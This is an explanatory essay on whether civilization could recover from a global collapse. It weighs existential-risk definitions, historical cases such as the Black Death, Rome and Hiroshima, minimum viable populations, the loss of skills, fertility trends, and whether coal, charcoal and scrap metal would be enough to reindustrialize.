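# Would civilization recover after a global collapse, and how likely is recovery?

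## What counts as collapse and recovery

A global collapse is the loss of industrial food, water, power, transport and government nearly everywhere at once. This has never happened, but a large nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an asteroid strike might cause it. A small group of researchers has tried to work out whether the survivors would die out, live as farmers and foragers for good, or rebuild something like today's civilization.

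In 2020, Michael Aird compiled Convergence Analysis' *Crucial questions for longtermists*, a list of open problems for people who give great moral weight to the far future. He asked how likely a collapse is to lead to each of five outcomes: extinction, permanent stagnation, recurrent collapse, "scarred" recovery and full recovery. In permanent stagnation, also called unrecoverable collapse, people survive but never regain industrial technology. In recurrent collapse, societies repeatedly rebuild and fall without ever reaching safety. A "scarred" or damaged recovery restores technology and wealth but leaves humanity's long-run prospects worse than before the disaster. A full recovery restores those prospects as well.

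These outcomes are hard to tell apart while they are happening. A farmer living five hundred years after a collapse could not tell whether her society had stagnated permanently or was recovering slowly.

### Why survivors do not settle the matter

An unrecoverable collapse is classed with extinction as an existential risk, even though people survive it and some might live well. This classification goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts dangers by how many people they affect and how severely. People can recover from an "endurable" disaster or find ways to cope with it, while a "terminal" one kills them or permanently cripples the kind of life they could have had. Existential risks are both global and terminal, and would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second part of that definition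 covers a collapse with survivors. Bostrom calls such an outcome a "crunch", and his main example is a primitive society that survives but never regains current technology.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord similarly defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He counts unrecoverable collapse as one, along with extinction and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization survives in a terrible form with no way out. On both accounts, the loss is mainly what later generations could have been and done. How much that loss matters compared with the deaths themselves is a separate dispute, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous.

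Whether a collapse meets Bostrom's definition of existential risk then depends on the word "permanently". He classes even a worldwide dark age as an endurable risk, provided that it passes. A collapse that lasted five thousand years and ended in a full recovery would be horrific but still fall outside his definition.

A collapse is unrecoverable only if the survivors die out fairly soon or some obstacle pushes the chance of regaining industry close to zero and keeps it there. Otherwise, even a small chance per century adds up if people last long enough. Suppose that in each century after a collapse humanity has a chance *r* of regaining industry and a chance *e* of dying out, and that neither chance changes. The probability that industry returns before extinction is then *r* / (*r* + *e*). If *r* is 1% and *e* is 0.1%, both invented for illustration, that probability is about 91%, although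 the average wait for either outcome is about nine thousand years.

Bostrom suggested that depleted resources could prevent recovery. Industrial society has used up much of the most accessible coal, oil and ore, which a primitive society might need to industrialize again. He added that surviving information about past technology could make recovery easier, and he judged a crunch, in which humanity survives but permanently loses its potential to develop further, much less probable than sudden extinction.

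### Different tests for collapse and for recovery

Estimates of the likelihood of collapse or recovery often measure different things. Luisa Rodriguez, in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause human extinction?* (2020), defines collapse by output. Her critical systems are industrial agriculture, water, power, transport, telecommunications and effective government, and a system has collapsed when it produces little or nothing of what it usually does. Civilization has collapsed when nearly all of these systems are down worldwide at the same time for more than six months. She then asks only whether such a collapse would lead fairly directly to extinction, within about a generation. She sets aside permanent stagnation, so a low probability of extinction in her study does not measure the chance of recovery.

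The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill instead defines collapse as society losing the ability to make most industrial and post-industrial technology. Happier World's video *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?* summarises his chapter on the subject in *What We Owe the Future*.

If the world's power stations and ports stood idle for a year but the engineers, manuals and machine tools survived, that could well be a collapse by Rodriguez's test but might not be by MacAskill's. A Happier World concludes that even the death of 99% of humanity would probably not be a collapse, because machines, buildings and written knowledge would remain and some of the 80 million survivors would have critical skills.

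People who use the same test for collapse still disagree about when it would be met. Rodriguez expects that if half of humanity died but infrastructure was undamaged, the remaining four billion people would keep critical systems running in at least some regions. Those she names as disagreeing include Lewis Dartnell, who wrote *The Knowledge*, a guide to rebuilding civilization from scratch. They think collapse is likely if that many people died, or even fewer, and often point out that tightly connecting global systems makes them more efficient but less robust.

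Luke Kemp, who studies the fall of states and empires at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, gives another definition in *Goliath's Curse* (2025). He says a societal collapse happens when several systems of power, such as government, the economy and population, crumble together, fairly fast and for a long time. This definition suits ancient history, and it includes many events in which people kept their knowledge of how to make things.

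Recovery most simply means regaining roughly today's level of technology, but some writers mean regaining today's population, and others mean restoring humanity's prospects. A rebuilt world of 500 million people with antibiotics and computers would have recovered its technology but not its population. A world that regained both under a lasting tyranny would still not have recovered its prospects. Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk, makes this last point in a comment on A Happier World's video. He thinks extinction through collapse and unrecoverable collapse are both unlikely, though he does not rule them out, and he thinks it is more important to ask which ethical and political systems would dominate a recovered world. Bostrom's standard is stricter in one respect, because a civilization that returned to the present level and then stopped advancing for good would count as a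 "crunch" even though it had recovered.

### What past disasters can show

The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans in the fourteenth century, and around a tenth of the people in the world. Europe took about two centuries to regain its earlier population. But the plague did little to slow the continent's technology or economy, according to A Happier World, so by the technological test there was hardly anything to recover from. Survivors even gained in some ways because labour became scarce. Kemp told the podcast The Great Simplification (2025) that workers could bargain with their landlords, real wages rose and people grew taller. The plague killed people but left fields, tools, workshops and books intact. It is decent evidence that a society can lose a third of its members and keep its skills, but much weaker evidence about a catastrophe that also burns cities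 or darkens the sky.

Rome looks far worse on the same scale. It was the first city to pass a million inhabitants, but it declined steeply in the fifth century, and Kemp puts its population after the fall at around 30,000. According to A Happier World, it did not pass its ancient peak until the 1930s, some 1,400 years later. That figure measures where people lived and is a poor guide to how long civilization needs to recover, because Italy already had railways, electricity and radio by the 1930s. As Kemp explained on The Great Simplification, conquest had paid for free grain in the capital. A city of that size made little sense once the empire that fed it was gone. Some residents died and others moved away, and archaeologists often cannot tell which, because country people leave few traces.

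Rome's fall was also uneven. Kemp writes that a woman born in Roman Britain in 360 who lived to sixty would have seen coinage, large towns and Latin disappear, while an aristocrat in southern France would have noticed little change except in who collected his taxes.

Hiroshima recovered fastest. The atomic bomb of 1945 killed around 140,000 people and destroyed or damaged nine in ten buildings. A Happier World recounts that within days a nearby bank had reopened, water pumps were working and limited rail service was running, and that within a decade the city had regained its population. So physical destruction need not hold people back for long when they can still draw on skills, supplies and institutions.

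A global collapse would remove that condition. Trains could run to Hiroshima because a rail network existed beyond it. When the western half of the Roman Empire broke up, the eastern half carried on from Constantinople for another thousand years. Plague-struck Europe was one region among several, and A Happier World notes that no known disaster of this sort has killed more than a fifth of humanity. No industrial civilization has ever collapsed as a whole. Hiroshima was an industrial city in an industrial country, while medieval Europe and ancient Rome were farming societies where most people already knew how to grow food.

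Even local collapses are not always followed by recovery. Cahokia, a city of earthen pyramids on the Mississippi, held 10,000 to 15,000 people around 1050 to 1100. According to Kemp, it lost half of them within fifty years of the first signs of trouble, and a little over a century later the site and a wide region around it were empty. The local culture survived in other communities for centuries, but nobody rebuilt the city, and settlers from another continent built the large cities that stand in the region today. Those settlers brought technology from societies that had kept advancing after Cahokia collapsed. After a global collapse, there would be no such societies.

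### Whether a modern collapse would be harder to reverse

Kemp thinks many past collapses benefited ordinary people because the states that fell had relied on extraction. His modern example is Somalia, whose government fell in 1991. A decade later, deaths in childbirth had dropped by 30% and infant mortality by 24%, and Somalia had improved on most indicators even relative to its neighbours. But other countries were still manufacturing medicines and fuel.

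Kemp is less reassuring about the future, which he calls "far grimmer than the past", partly because of how people now live. A hunter-gatherer in ice-age Europe used about 4,000 calories of energy a day for all purposes, while the average European now uses around 230,000. Wheat, rice and maize supply about two-thirds of the world's food energy. Past collapses hit cities much harder than the countryside, and since 2007–8 more than half of humanity has lived in cities. The early farmers whom Kemp discussed on The Great Simplification could scatter when their settlements broke down and later come together again, but office workers in a city of ten million would have no obvious place to go.

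Kemp's British publisher, Penguin, writes that a future collapse will likely be "global, swift and irreversible", while the American edition's page, Penguin Random House's *Goliath's Curse*, describes it as "long-lasting and more dire than ever before". Of the two, only an irreversible collapse would be an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition. Kemp's best-known line, "Self-termination is most likely", which he told the *Guardian* journalist Damian Carrington in *'Self-termination is most likely'* (2025), doesn't settle which description is right, because it is a forecast of where present arms races and concentrations of power lead, not an estimate of what survivors could rebuild.

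The optimists begin with the people who would survive. Rodriguez thinks direct extinction is unlikely even after losses far beyond anything in history, and A Happier World expects humanity to recover from losing 99% of its members, though perhaps only after centuries. Much of this is compatible with Kemp's argument. Because we depend on cities, three grains and vast amounts of energy, a collapse would probably kill enormous numbers of people and set the survivors back a long way. That dependence would make recovery impossible only if too few people remained, or if they lost too much knowledge or lacked the materials to rebuild. Kemp's historical evidence comes from agrarian states, so it cannot show that an industrial society's collapse would be irreversible, just as Hiroshima's recovery cannot show that it would be brief.

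### The steps back

For civilization to recover, enough people would first have to survive the catastrophe and the years without industrial food. The lowest threshold is the minimum viable population, the smallest group with enough genetic diversity to repopulate. The survivors would need to farm, and to keep or relearn much technical knowledge. Their numbers would then have to grow, because a village that grows its own food cannot spare people to smelt steel or make glass. Convergence Analysis lists the population needed for specialisation and technological development as a separate question from the genetic minimum, and that population could be many times larger. The survivors would then have to rebuild industry with whatever fuels and metals they could still reach.

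The probabilities of success at each step multiply. If each of five steps had a 90% chance of success, given success in the ones before it, the chance of completing all five would be only 59%. However, that calculation allows one attempt per step, and most steps can be tried again unless humanity goes extinct. For example, a region that fails to industrialise in one century may manage it in a later one, or its neighbours may. A society that recovered fully would again be able to build weapons that could cause its collapse, and it would have whatever institutions and values had developed during its recovery.

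## Would enough people survive, keep their knowledge and multiply?

To judge the risk of direct extinction, Rodriguez imagined three catastrophes, each worse than the one before.

| People killed | Immediate survivors | Other damage | Numbers after the hunger, fighting and disasters that follow | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | 10 to 100 million, if civilization collapses at all | "Exceedingly unlikely" |
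| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure, nuclear winter | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | "Very unlikely" |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | The same, plus biological weapons | Tens of thousands | "Fairly unlikely" |

She uses "very unlikely" to mean a chance of between 1% and 10%, and she thinks the third catastrophe adds another 10% to 20% to that risk. She expects extinction to become more likely than not once the number of immediate survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000, even if the catastrophe does no harm to buildings or the climate.

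She presents this as a first step. She spent five to ten hours researching how people would feed themselves after the mildest catastrophe and an hour or two on whether they would kill each other, so her conclusions are informed guesses.

### Getting through the first years

Most city dwellers could not feed themselves without shops. Rodriguez takes this problem seriously and cites accounts in Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* of well-equipped European explorers who starved where local people lived comfortably. When the Franklin expedition was stranded in the Arctic, its more than a hundred explorers never learned to hunt as the Inuit did.

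One to two billion people already live by subsistence farming. If half of them died in a pandemic and only a tenth of the rest kept their land, tools and seed, at least 50 million people would still be growing their own food.

Everyone else would depend on what Dartnell calls the grace period, the time in which survivors can live on leftover food, fuel and goods while they learn to farm or fish. Its length depends on how many people share the leftovers. Rodriguez estimates that supplies would last billions of people several months to a year, and hundreds of millions or fewer up to a decade or more. She calculates that 800,000 people would have enough of even the scarcest goods for fifty years, though many would spoil long before then. She assumes that people eat the most perishable food first, and calls her estimates very rough. A commenter on her study pointed out that the world holds only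 about three months of food just before the northern harvest, compared with six at the end of the year.

Some places would also escape the worst of the damage. In the models Rodriguez cites, a nuclear war between the United States and Russia cools the Northern Hemisphere by 10 to 30°C but the Southern Hemisphere by only 5 to 10°C. Farming could probably continue in Australia and New Zealand, and perhaps in parts of South America and central Africa. The cold would lift within about ten years. Fallout would be patchy too. Scaling down an older estimate, Rodriguez guesses that today's American and Russian arsenals could leave lethal fallout on up to 7.5% of the Northern Hemisphere's land.

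She expects survivors to kill one another over what remains before they reach a stable food supply. In the mildest case, this would reduce four billion survivors to 100 million or fewer. Commenters criticized this forecast as either too pessimistic or too optimistic. One argued that if half of humanity died, each survivor would have twice as much farmland, fuel and machinery, and that food production per person did not break down after the Black Death. Another replied that in a pandemic heading for 50% mortality, workers would stay away from critical industries, and people too frightened of infection to cooperate in large groups might end up hunting and gathering. The Black Death comparison is reassuring only if people are willing to go back to work while the disease is still around.

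Another commenter doubted Rodriguez's expectation that the fighting would stop once there was enough food, because people who had lost nearly everyone they knew might fight for revenge or power. The commenter still agreed that conventional weapons were unlikely to drive humanity extinct.

### The smallest viable population

Rodriguez puts the minimum viable population at 100 to 1,000 people with a reasonable balance of the sexes. A thousand people is about one in eight million of those alive today. Falling below that level need not be fatal. She notes that the world's ten million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several inherited diseases, but their numbers still grew quickly.

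That threshold accounts only for inbreeding. A population may need many more people to withstand droughts, epidemics and bad luck, and biologists' estimates often include these risks. This is why Rodriguez can accept a genetic minimum of 1,000 or less and still expect 8,000 survivors worldwide to die out more often than not.

The survivors would also have to find each other. If 800,000 people were scattered across the world in bands of ten, each band would have to cross an area about the size of Oxfordshire to meet another. Rodriguez thinks enough of them would come together within a generation using roads, leftover cars, signal fires and home-made radios, unless fear of infection kept them apart for decades.

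### Safety in numbers

Much of her confidence comes from a simple calculation. Suppose that each of *n* groups has a probability *p* of dying out, and that what happens to one group has no bearing on the others. The probability that all of them die out is then *pⁿ*. Rodriguez takes 8 million survivors and supposes, far more gloomily than she believes, that *p* is 99%:

- 800 groups of 10,000 people: 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000
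- 80 groups of 100,000 people: 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45%
- 8 groups of a million people: 0.99⁸, or about 92%

The risk climbs because *p* stays at 99% while the groups get bigger, so these results aren't a warning against living in large groups. If a group of 100,000 were made up of ten neighbouring groups of 10,000 with independent fates, the chance of losing all ten would be 0.99¹⁰, about 90%, and with 80 such groups of 100,000 the risk of extinction would again be 1 in 3,000. Keeping *p* at 99% for the whole group assumes that its ten parts survive or die out together. The entire difference between 1 in 3,000 and 92% therefore comes from how far neighbours share the same fate.

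Even under Rodriguez's own assumptions, the risk of extinction with only 800,000 survivors depends on how they are grouped. She gives a group of 10,000 at most a 90% chance of dying out, and a group of 100,000 at most an 80% chance. At those upper limits, the risk that every group dies out is about 1 in 5,000 if there are 80 groups of 10,000, but just under 17% if there are eight groups of 100,000.

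Rodriguez acknowledges that her figures are too low if the groups' fates are correlated. One way to allow for this is to include a probability *c* that a single shared cause kills every group, which makes the total risk *c* + (1 − *c*)*pⁿ*. If *c* is 5%, an invented figure, the 800 groups of 10,000 face a risk of about 5.03% instead of 0.03%, and adding more groups could not bring it below 5%.

A climate that ruined crops everywhere would be a shared cause of this kind. So would a catastrophe that left only one region habitable, because a single drought or weapon could then reach everyone. Rodriguez adds that survivors of the same horror might share a distrust that stopped them from cooperating. Our own ignorance also belongs in *c*. If someone sees a 5% chance that farming without industrial supplies is so much harder than Rodriguez believes that every group would fail, having more groups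 does not lower that chance, because the mistake would apply to all of them.

Droughts and epidemics have destroyed many societies without threatening the whole species, because people lived far apart. That history is encouraging about natural causes, but we can learn little from it about engineered pathogens, which are part of Rodriguez's third case.

### What survivors would still know how to do

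A population could be large enough to survive and still lose the skills that industry needs. In Wiblin and Harris's interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (2021), Rodriguez argues that the most valuable knowledge tends to be the most widespread. Few people can perform brain surgery, but many know that germs cause disease, and that knowledge would save many women in childbirth. She estimated that lots of chemists with doctorates would remain even if 99% of people died. She expected some critical occupations to disappear only if around 99.99% died.

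By her figures, more deaths would make the leftover supplies last longer but leave fewer experts to use them. Counting surviving experts can mislead, because no single person knows how to run a power grid. Many workers each know part of it and their manuals cover some of the rest, so a region might keep most of its electrical engineers and still be unable to restart the grid.

Books would fill some of the gaps in survivors' knowledge. Rodriguez searched the *SAS Survival Handbook* for the facts that might have saved Henrich's explorers and found almost all of them, or close substitutes. But much skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice and cannot fully write it down. For example, someone who has read how to judge the heat of iron by its colour will still ruin a lot of iron while learning to do it.

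Rodriguez also told Wiblin and Harris about Bosnians who put car engines in rivers to generate electricity during the war, and prisoners of war who built radios from gum wrappers and pennies. These people had grown up with electricity and radio. Adult survivors of a collapse would have that advantage, but their great-grandchildren might know only that such things once existed.

Small populations can lose skills even without a disaster, a process known as the Tasmanian effect. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from the Australian mainland more than ten thousand years ago, and its few thousand inhabitants later gave up bone tools and catching fish. In 2004 Henrich proposed that this happened because most pupils copy a master imperfectly. A skill then declines unless so many people try to learn it that at least one of them surpasses the master. In his model, average skill changes in each generation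 by

−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*),

where *N* is the number of learners, α is how much a typical copy loses and β is how widely the copies vary. Skill holds steady when *N* is about *e* to the power (α/β − 0.577). If α/β is 7, that takes about 600 learners, and if it is 10, about 12,000. On this account, a somewhat harder skill needs a vastly larger population, and an isolated town might keep archery while losing metallurgy.

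Archaeologists dispute how well the model fits Tasmania, where people may have stopped fishing because other food provided more for the same effort. The claim that some Tasmanians could no longer make fire, which Rodriguez repeated in the interview, is doubtful.

The Torres Islands, in what is now northern Vanuatu, are a clearer case of people losing a useful skill. The anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers reported in 1912 that the islanders had no canoes and made do with bamboo rafts. He thought the specialists who built canoes had died out, and that the craft and its rites had been lost with them. The islanders had good reason to want canoes, but that was not enough to preserve the skill.

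Builders in western Europe largely stopped making Roman concrete after the empire fell, even though scribes kept copying the treatise in which Vitruvius describes mixing lime with volcanic ash. Hardly anyone was still paying for great domes and harbours, and the workshops that had built them were gone.

Rodriguez suggested to Wiblin and Harris that we could store technology as the Svalbard vault stores seeds, keeping well-preserved machines in many parts of the world, each with a book explaining how it works. These stores would probably help most in the first generation or two, while a few people could still demonstrate what the books describe. Later readers would find both the language and the machines unfamiliar. They could still reinvent what they had lost, knowing from the ruins that it was possible, but that could take centuries.

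### Whether their numbers would grow again

Repopulation looks easy because growth compounds. If a share *s* of humanity survives and the population then grows at a rate *g* per year, it returns to its old level in ln(1/*s*) / ln(1 + *g*) years. At 2.2%, the fastest the world population has ever grown, recovering from a 90% loss takes about a century. At 1%, which Rodriguez associates with farming societies, it takes a little over two centuries, and recovering from a 99.999% loss takes about 1,200 years. The most pessimistic combination in the interview, a 99.9% loss followed by 0.1% growth, would take about 7,000 years.

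Growth of 1% a year is high as a long-run average for farmers. At that rate, a village of 1,000 people would grow to 800 million, roughly the world's population in 1750, in under 1,400 years, but by 1750 people had been farming for about 10,000 years. After a collapse, though, good land would be plentiful, so growth of 1% or more is plausible until the land fills up again. In Wiblin and Harris's interview, Wiblin compares the survivors to settlers in the early United States, whose numbers grew very quickly.

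All of these calculations assume that people have enough children. The economists Geruso and Spears think that may not be true even without a catastrophe (*Depopulation and Longtermism*, in Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad's *Essays on Longtermism*, 2025). They estimate that if the whole world reached the present US birth rate and stayed there, fewer than 30 billion more people would ever live, compared with about 120 billion born so far. Annual births would fall from around 140 million in 2022 to 20 million by 2350, a level last seen in the ninth century.

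The decline is exponential. Geruso and Spears use an American rate of 1.66 children per woman in *With a Whimper*, a 2023 draft of the chapter. Replacement takes about 2.05 rather than 2 because slightly more boys than girls are born. At 1.66, each generation is about a fifth smaller than the one before, and the population halves roughly every century.

Geruso and Spears see no reason to expect births to recover automatically. In their draft, they report "precisely zero examples of rebound" to a rate that would prevent depopulation among populations whose fertility has fallen low. Chappell (2025), in *Debate*, a discussion of their book *After the Spike*, writes that no such rebound has occurred in any of the 26 countries where the birth rate has fallen below 1.9 children per woman. Policies that encourage childbearing can raise births in a given year, but Geruso and Spears (2026) argue in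 *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* that such policies may barely change how many children women have over their lives.

The draft does not treat population decline as certain, and cites a forecast that implies a 10% chance of reversal by 2300. *Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2024) shows that even if the decline reverses, the size at which the world's population might eventually settle depends on when births begin to rise.

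Geruso and Spears worry about a small population partly because they think material progress depends on having many people. More people have more ideas, and one person's idea can benefit everyone. Large markets also support narrow specialities. *Population Flows and the Speed of History* (Kuruc, 2023) cites work by the economist Charles Jones in which standard models predict that economic growth ends entirely when population declines. That result is about progress at the technological frontier, whereas survivors of a collapse would mostly be copying old ideas, which takes fewer inventors. They would still need enough people to mine, smelt, build machines and teach. Nobody knows how many that is, and Geruso and Spears leave open whether a much smaller population could sustain a complex modern economy.

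Depopulation could make recovery harder even if it came before the catastrophe. If the world's population had already shrunk to 800 million, a disaster that killed 99.99% of people would leave 80,000 survivors instead of 800,000. Eighty thousand is the top of the range in which Rodriguez expects extinction to become more likely than not.

The evidence on births applies less well to the aftermath of a collapse. The countries where births never returned to replacement level kept their schools, pensions, cities and contraceptives, and none went back to subsistence farming. In a farming village, parents have more reason to want children, who work from an early age and later support them. Modern contraceptives would also soon run out after a collapse. Survivors would need larger families to maintain their numbers. If 40% of children died before adulthood, for example, replacement would take about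 3.4 births per woman.

Selection might also favour growth. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, argue that people from large families tend to have large families too, so their descendants make up a growing share of the population. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues replied in 2022 that this inheritance does not guarantee long-run growth, because children do not always follow their parents. A community that averages four children per woman but keeps only 45% of them in its way of life has an effective fertility rate of 1.8, so it shrinks.

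That reply is weaker after a collapse, because children in an isolated farming community would have few other ways of life to join. Even one community that kept growing could repopulate a continent in one or two thousand years. Low fertility seems more likely to cause trouble later. A society that had regained cities, schools and contraception might stop growing at 300 million people, and would then have to sustain modern industry with less than a twentieth of today's population.

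## Could industry be rebuilt, with what fuel and how soon?

A growing population of farmers would need a great deal of fuel to make much steel, cement or glass. Britain, the first country to industrialize, began with coal that lay close to the surface. Miners have since taken most of the coal that was so easy to reach.

### What coal did the first time

Before coal, people could burn only what the land grew. Plants turn about 0.1% of the sun's energy into plant matter, as Warde (2024) explains in *The organic economy*, and firewood made up roughly half of all the energy Europeans used. Growing more firewood required land that could have grown food. Coal provided energy without using that land because it stores many millions of years of growth from ancient forests.

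Warde (2025) argues in *The rise of coal* that Britain turned to coal because it was cheaper than firewood, not because the country had run out of trees, as people long believed. A miner could cut more fuel in an hour than a woodcutter, coal needed no drying, and a wagonload of it held far more heat. Coal overtook firewood in the 1660s and 1670s. By 1800 people were burning about ten times as much coal as wood, and replacing that coal with firewood would have required covering all of England with carefully managed woodland.

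Much of this coal heated homes, burned lime for mortar, boiled salt and brewed beer. Ironmasters began using it later, once they learned to turn it into coke by baking out the impurities that spoiled the metal. The first steam engines pumped water out of the mines, which flooded as they got deeper. These engines used so much fuel that they were worth running only at the pithead, where coal cost almost nothing. By the end of their partnership, Matthew Boulton and James Watt had built almost 500 improved engines to pump water and drive machinery, according to the book chapter *wood to coal*.

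Dartnell describes a feedback loop in which coal, iron and steam engines each helped to produce the others. MacAskill quotes him on this in *What We Owe the Future*, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. Survivors of a collapse would have trouble starting that loop, because they might know that coal lies three hundred metres down but have no way to drain a shaft that deep.

### How much easy coal is left

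Rodriguez is fairly optimistic about fuel in a second study, written under Dartnell's supervision and published in 2022. She cites the North Antelope Rochelle mine in Wyoming, the largest coal mine in the world. It produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice what Great Britain mined in 1850. By 2020 its output had dropped to 66 million tons, still more than Britain's in 1850. She thinks people could reach the coal without especially advanced technology because it is a surface mine.

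That last step is doubtful. Modern surface miners use enormous machines to strip away tens of metres of earth and rock, and people with picks and carts could not do the same on any useful scale. The abandoned pits would leave some coal exposed, at least until they flooded or their sides slumped. But Wyoming is also far from the sea, whereas Britain's early mines were close to ports and rivers. Warde stresses that transport made up most of the price of fuel when it travelled any distance.

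Worldwide estimates of recoverable fossil fuels don't show how much survivors could mine either, because they all include deep seams that only a modern mining company can work. John Halstead's 2022 forum post on climate change and longtermism cites estimates of 1 to 3 trillion tonnes of carbon in recoverable fossil fuels, while humanity has burned roughly half a trillion so far. *The 1,000 GtC Coal Question*, a paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, reports that estimates of recoverable coal fell by two-thirds over three decades.

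MacAskill sees reindustrialization as the most worrying step in recovery. According to Astral Codex Ten, he thinks the few large coal deposits left near the surface may be enough for only one more industrialization. Besides climate change, his reason to stop mining coal is that people would need it after a calamity that destroyed civilization, as he told Big Issue in *Act now to stop Terminator future, says ethicist William MacAskill*.

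He has even raised the idea of buying a mine to keep it shut. This would fail on American federal land, where a leaseholder who doesn't dig the coal loses the lease. *The Case for a Strategic U.S. Coal Reserve for Climate and Catastrophes* suggests lobbying the government to set coal aside, as it already does with oil. Either plan helps only if somebody would otherwise have burned that coal, because survivors could just as easily use a shallow seam that a country had abandoned for cheaper solar power.

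### Wood, water and wind

In a 2015 *Aeon* essay, Dartnell asked whether a society could industrialize without fossil fuels. His answer, quoted in Long Now's *how hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch*, was "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult."

Electricity is the easier part. In an extract quoted in Isegoria's *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?* (2015), Dartnell imagines a society that connects generators to windmills and waterwheels, and later builds hydroelectric dams and electric railways. Rodriguez mentions a traditional windmill that produced more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year after researchers fitted it with a generator. The average American uses about 90,000 kilowatt-hours of energy of all kinds a year, so a town of 10,000 people using energy at that rate would need some 18,000 such windmills. A town that needed power only for lights, radios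 and a machine shop could manage with a few.

Heat is harder to supply, because making iron, brick, cement and glass takes very high temperatures, and Dartnell doubts that mirrors focusing sunlight could run a blast furnace. Ironmaking also needs carbon to remove the oxygen bound to the iron in ore. Charcoal, which is made from wood, can provide both. Smiths relied on it for most of history, and *Collections* (2020), from the history blog ACOUP, estimates that wood was the largest input to pre-modern ironmaking by an order of magnitude.

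The difficulty with charcoal is the land it takes. Dartnell, in the closing part of his essay, reprinted in Subrealism's *your species cannot reboot its civilizational OS without fossil fuels* (2016), estimates that a hectare of coppice, woodland that regrows from its stumps after cutting, yields as much energy each year as 5 to 10 tonnes of coal. At that rate, replacing Britain's coal in 1850 would have taken 5 to 10 million hectares, or between a fifth and a little under half of Great Britain. Warde's comparison is much less favourable, with all of England needed to replace the smaller amount of coal burned in 1800. He starts from what English woods and hedges supplied at the time, while Dartnell assumes a far higher yield. Neither counts the energy lost in making charcoal, which is often more than half of the energy in the wood.

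Sweden provides a precedent for smelting iron without coal. It was one of Europe's main iron exporters in the eighteenth century, and its furnaces ran on charcoal. But it exported only around 50,000 tonnes a year, whereas Britain's coke-fired furnaces made more than two million tonnes in 1850. Brazil still smelts some of its iron with charcoal, and *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels?* (Lall 2015), a summary of Dartnell's essay, presents Brazil as the answer to how to rebuild without fossil fuels. However, most Brazilian steel mills use coke, and the charcoal producers have chainsaws and lorries, which survivors might lack.

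Having fewer people would ease the shortage. Warde calculates that Europe's land would have to be about 30 times more productive than it was before coal to supply all the energy Europeans use today. So a thirtieth of Europe's current population, about 25 million people, could in principle have as much energy each as Europeans do now. Great Britain had only about 10 million people in 1800, so a population may be able to be large enough for industry and still small enough to live off its forests. But a population growing at 1% a year doubles every 70 years, so this wouldn't last indefinitely. The wood would also be spread over a whole continent, with only carts and boats to move it, so Dartnell looks to places such as Scandinavia and Canada, where large forests grow near fast-flowing streams.

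He also worries that without nearly free coal, engineers might never get the practice they need to build efficient steam engines, because the early ones used too much fuel to be worth building otherwise. But Watt's separate condenser cut an engine's fuel needs by about three-quarters, and anyone with a diagram of it could start with that design. Waterwheels could meanwhile drive the machine shops, as they drove Britain's early cotton mills.

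### Metal from the ruins

Survivors would have a great advantage over the first ironmasters because the metal would already be above ground. The world has roughly 30 billion tonnes of steel in use, which would be several hundred tonnes per person if 1% of humanity survived. Melting scrap also takes much less energy than smelting ore, and needs no carbon to remove oxygen. Rodriguez describes a machinist who built a whole metalworking shop in the 1980s from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap, which others have since repeated. Salvaged parts could save even more time. The first precise metal screws took two or three centuries of gradual improvement, but a survivor who found one in an old lathe could use it to cut more.

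Rust limits this windfall. If bare steel in damp air loses 0.05 millimetres a year from each side, a car panel one millimetre thick would be gone in ten years and a 20-millimetre girder in two hundred. Dry climates and intact concrete would protect some steel for much longer, and copper and aluminium corrode far more slowly. Rust is chemically much like iron ore, so it could be smelted back into metal, but that takes charcoal or coke. A society that recovered within a century or two would therefore still have metal to reuse, but after two thousand years most of the iron would have to be smelted again.

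Industry needs sulphur to make sulphuric acid, which is used in fertilizer, batteries and explosives. Rodriguez notes that people have already taken most of the sulphur from easily reached volcanic deposits, but survivors could get it by roasting pyrite, a common mineral, if they knew the chemistry. She thinks phosphorus for fertilizer will remain plentiful for centuries. A commenter replied that miners take the easiest phosphate rock first, so a society starting again would pay much more for phosphate.

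### Was the Industrial Revolution likely or lucky?

Even with enough fuel and metal, survivors might not industrialize. Farming arose independently in several parts of the world within about five thousand years, once the climate had settled after the last ice age. Rodriguez considers this good evidence that people would farm again. Industry began only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. British methods then spread so quickly that no other society had much time to develop its own, so we would expect only one independent start whether industrialization is easy or hard.

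Historians have looked for earlier societies that came close to industrializing. Under the Northern Song dynasty, from 960 to 1127, China had blast furnaces, printing, water-powered textile machinery and ships that could carry hundreds of tons. Registered households rose from 6.2 million in 980 to 17.5 million in 1101. The economic historian Eric Jones sees the beginnings of an industrial revolution there, which stalled in the thirteenth century as the Song dynasty fell. Rome also had growing trade, coal mining and property rights around the first century. ACOUP's *Collections* (2022) questions whether Rome came close, arguing that an unusually complex or efficient farming economy doesn't seem to have been what mattered most for industrialization.

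Rodriguez sorts explanations of the Industrial Revolution into three groups. Some scholars think a growing market was enough, in which case Rome and Song China were unlucky not to industrialize. Others think abundant natural resources, including those of colonies, were also necessary. A third group thinks Britain also needed particular institutions and a culture of invention, and one version of this view stresses that high wages and cheap energy made it profitable to replace workers with machines. In Warde's account, a commercial economy happened to be near accessible coal at a time when modest transport improvements could bring that coal to most of the population, so he sees no need for "special British genius".

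If Warde's explanation is right, survivors couldn't simply repeat Britain's route to industry, however inventive they were. Commercial economies have appeared many times and probably would again, but the shallow coal beside Britain's ports is largely gone.

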